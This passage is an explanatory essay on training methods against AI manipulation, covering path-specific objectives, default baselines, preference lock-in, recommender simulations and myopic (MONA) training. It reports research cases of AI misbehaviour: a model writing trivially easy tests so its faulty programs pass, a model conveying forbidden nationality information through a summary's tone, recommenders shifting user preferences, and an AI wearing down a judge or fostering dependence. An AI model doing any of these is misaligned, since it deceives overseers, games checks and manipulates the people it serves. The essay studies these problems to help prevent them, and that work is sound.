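The mathematics doesn't determine which preferences to treat as delicate either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but if it does, she feels energized and wants more nudges. Many people would object to what the AI does to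 Bob but not to what it does to Diana. The two models have the same states, transitions and rewards, though, so they give a designer no reason to treat only Bob's preferences as delicate.

The main objection to the bypassing account also applies to path-specific training. The training rewards whatever works through E, including true facts the AI selected to mislead and test results it invented. It would give the prosecutor who chose the investigation for its conviction rate no reason to change anything. Training might even make misleading evidence more common, because an AI that can no longer gain from tone can persuade only through what looks like evidence.

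### Choosing a default course

Designers also have to decide what the delicate state would have done by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline:

| Baseline | Default course of the delicate state | Example: the judge's fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What would happen under a trusted policy | Fatigue after reading the bare list |
| State | What usually happens | Slightly more fatigue every hour |
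| Fixed | No change | Fatigue on arrival |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. The other baselines are rougher substitutes. These baselines determine what sort of judge the AI learns to address, unlike baselines for harm, which are used to determine whether a message left someone worse off.

Suppose the trusted policy is to do what the developers' salesperson would have done, and that person's charm would have given F = 4. With that as the default, the bare list wins approval, because 2 + 4 = 6. The AI still can't gain by changing the judge's mood, but it gets the benefit of the salesperson's charm without having to explain anything. A policy baseline therefore needs a default that isn't manipulative, and choosing one requires some prior idea of what manipulation is.

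A fixed baseline can go out of date. If a review lasts a week, the AI learns to write for the judge as they were on Monday, when they were fresh, even if by Friday they can hardly follow a page. The problem is worse with preferences. If designers fix Bob's preferences as the baseline after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the AI does best if it keeps showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

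Policy and state baselines let preferences change as they would have without the AI. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, this gives up the chance to help people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. That is a serious loss for a therapy chatbot or a tutor, whose whole purpose may be to influence people.

Ignoring an influence also doesn't always prevent it. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves his present ambition makes him a poet, and he then stops wanting to be one. The AI gets no credit for changing his preferences, but it can't give him what he now wants without changing them. This happens with both the fixed baseline and the natural one.

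Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. One of their own proposals permits an influence only if every version of the person the AI could bring about would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it also prevents the AI from getting Diana off the couch.

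### Influence without a motive

A path-specific objective removes a reason to change the delicate state without adding a reason to leave it alone. That is safe only if the state is also "stable", meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and face competing attempts to influence them. Stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

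Their simulation, which came from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), turned out to be unstable. In it, recommender systems choose among ten topics for ten types of user. Users who click come back more often. By assumption, users also grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful ones. This selection favors systems whose earlier recommendations made users easier to predict, so it creates an incentive to change what users like.

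Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then scored the systems as if preferences had followed their default course. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted more slowly than in ordinary training, while accuracy stayed about the same and loyalty changed just as much. All three baselines worked about equally well, though the policy baseline did slightly better.

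But the drift didn't stop. Preferences changed even when a system recommended topics entirely at random, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate system shows people the same topics more often, so it speeds up the drift without any incentive to do so. (The researchers built this effect into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how much real users would change.)

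The clear, exhausting report in the judge's table has the same problem. Path-specific training rewards it as much as the clear, short one, so the AI has no reason to prefer the short one. Suppose the real judge is stricter than the one in training and approves only reports that score at least 8. The exhausting report scores 9 and is approved, but it would have scored 6 and been rejected if it hadn't worn the judge down.

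This is manipulation on the bypassing account, because the judge's fatigue decided the verdict, but not on an account that requires intent, because the AI gained nothing from the fatigue in training. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method as creating an agent that doesn't *intend* to affect the delicate state, in roughly Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. So the designer uses a condition on the paths into the judge, but training secures a condition on why the AI chose its message. If the software is unsafe, the patients are just as badly off whether or not anyone intended the judge's fatigue.

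One could give the AI a reason to avoid such side effects. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on users' past behavior to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. It then penalizes recommenders for moving preferences away from a "safe" course, such as the one they would take under random recommendations. In simulations, the penalized recommenders avoided manipulative behavior and still kept users engaged.

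Penalizing any change in the judge's mood, however, would discourage honest warnings. An AI that found a dangerous bug would lose reward for alarming the judge, so it might mention the bug only in passing. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive either way is often better, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

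### Habits and hidden incentives

An AI can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. If F is delicate, later training neither rewards nor penalizes the guilt trips that a language model learned from human writing, so the model may keep using them.

The incentive can also return. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive, for instance by limiting what a system can affect, from hiding it by training the system on an inaccurate causal model. Path-specific objectives hide it, since real judges remain just as easy to tire. In simple tests by Krueger and colleagues, ordinary learning algorithms ignored the chance to improve their future results by changing their own environment. Some began to take it when the researchers added an outer round of selection among the algorithms, without changing the rewards. Similarly, a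 hospital that later retrained its AI on real verdicts would again reward it for exhausting people.

### Ignoring the future instead

Designers can avoid dividing up the judge's mind by cutting the paths from the AI's present action to its later rewards. *MONA*, on which Farquhar also worked, trains an AI to maximize only the reward for its present step. That reward can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later, but not what actually happens later. An AI trained this way has no incentive to report accurately on fifty releases just so that the judge will trust it on the fifty-first, because its reward for each report doesn't include anything it later gains from that trust.

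In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its faulty programs could pass. The model trained with the new method scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

The method doesn't stop an AI from manipulating whoever approves its current step, and the researchers say it can't prevent a single flattering answer. Their experiment with loan applications also shows that a closed path can easily reopen. A model had to summarize each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. When the reward for the summary depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

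Shortsightedness can also encourage some kinds of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that clickbait earns clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

With other kinds of influence, planning slightly further ahead is enough to create the problem. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice and earns approval in each round of a conversation. In one example, the best policy over fifteen rounds is to answer, but over sixteen rounds it is to make the person more dependent first. Resetting the memory soon enough removes that incentive, though it doesn't restore what the person has already lost. The model includes people who follow the advice and people who ignore it, but not people who use it to work out a plan of their own, which is roughly what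 the judge does along the reasons path.
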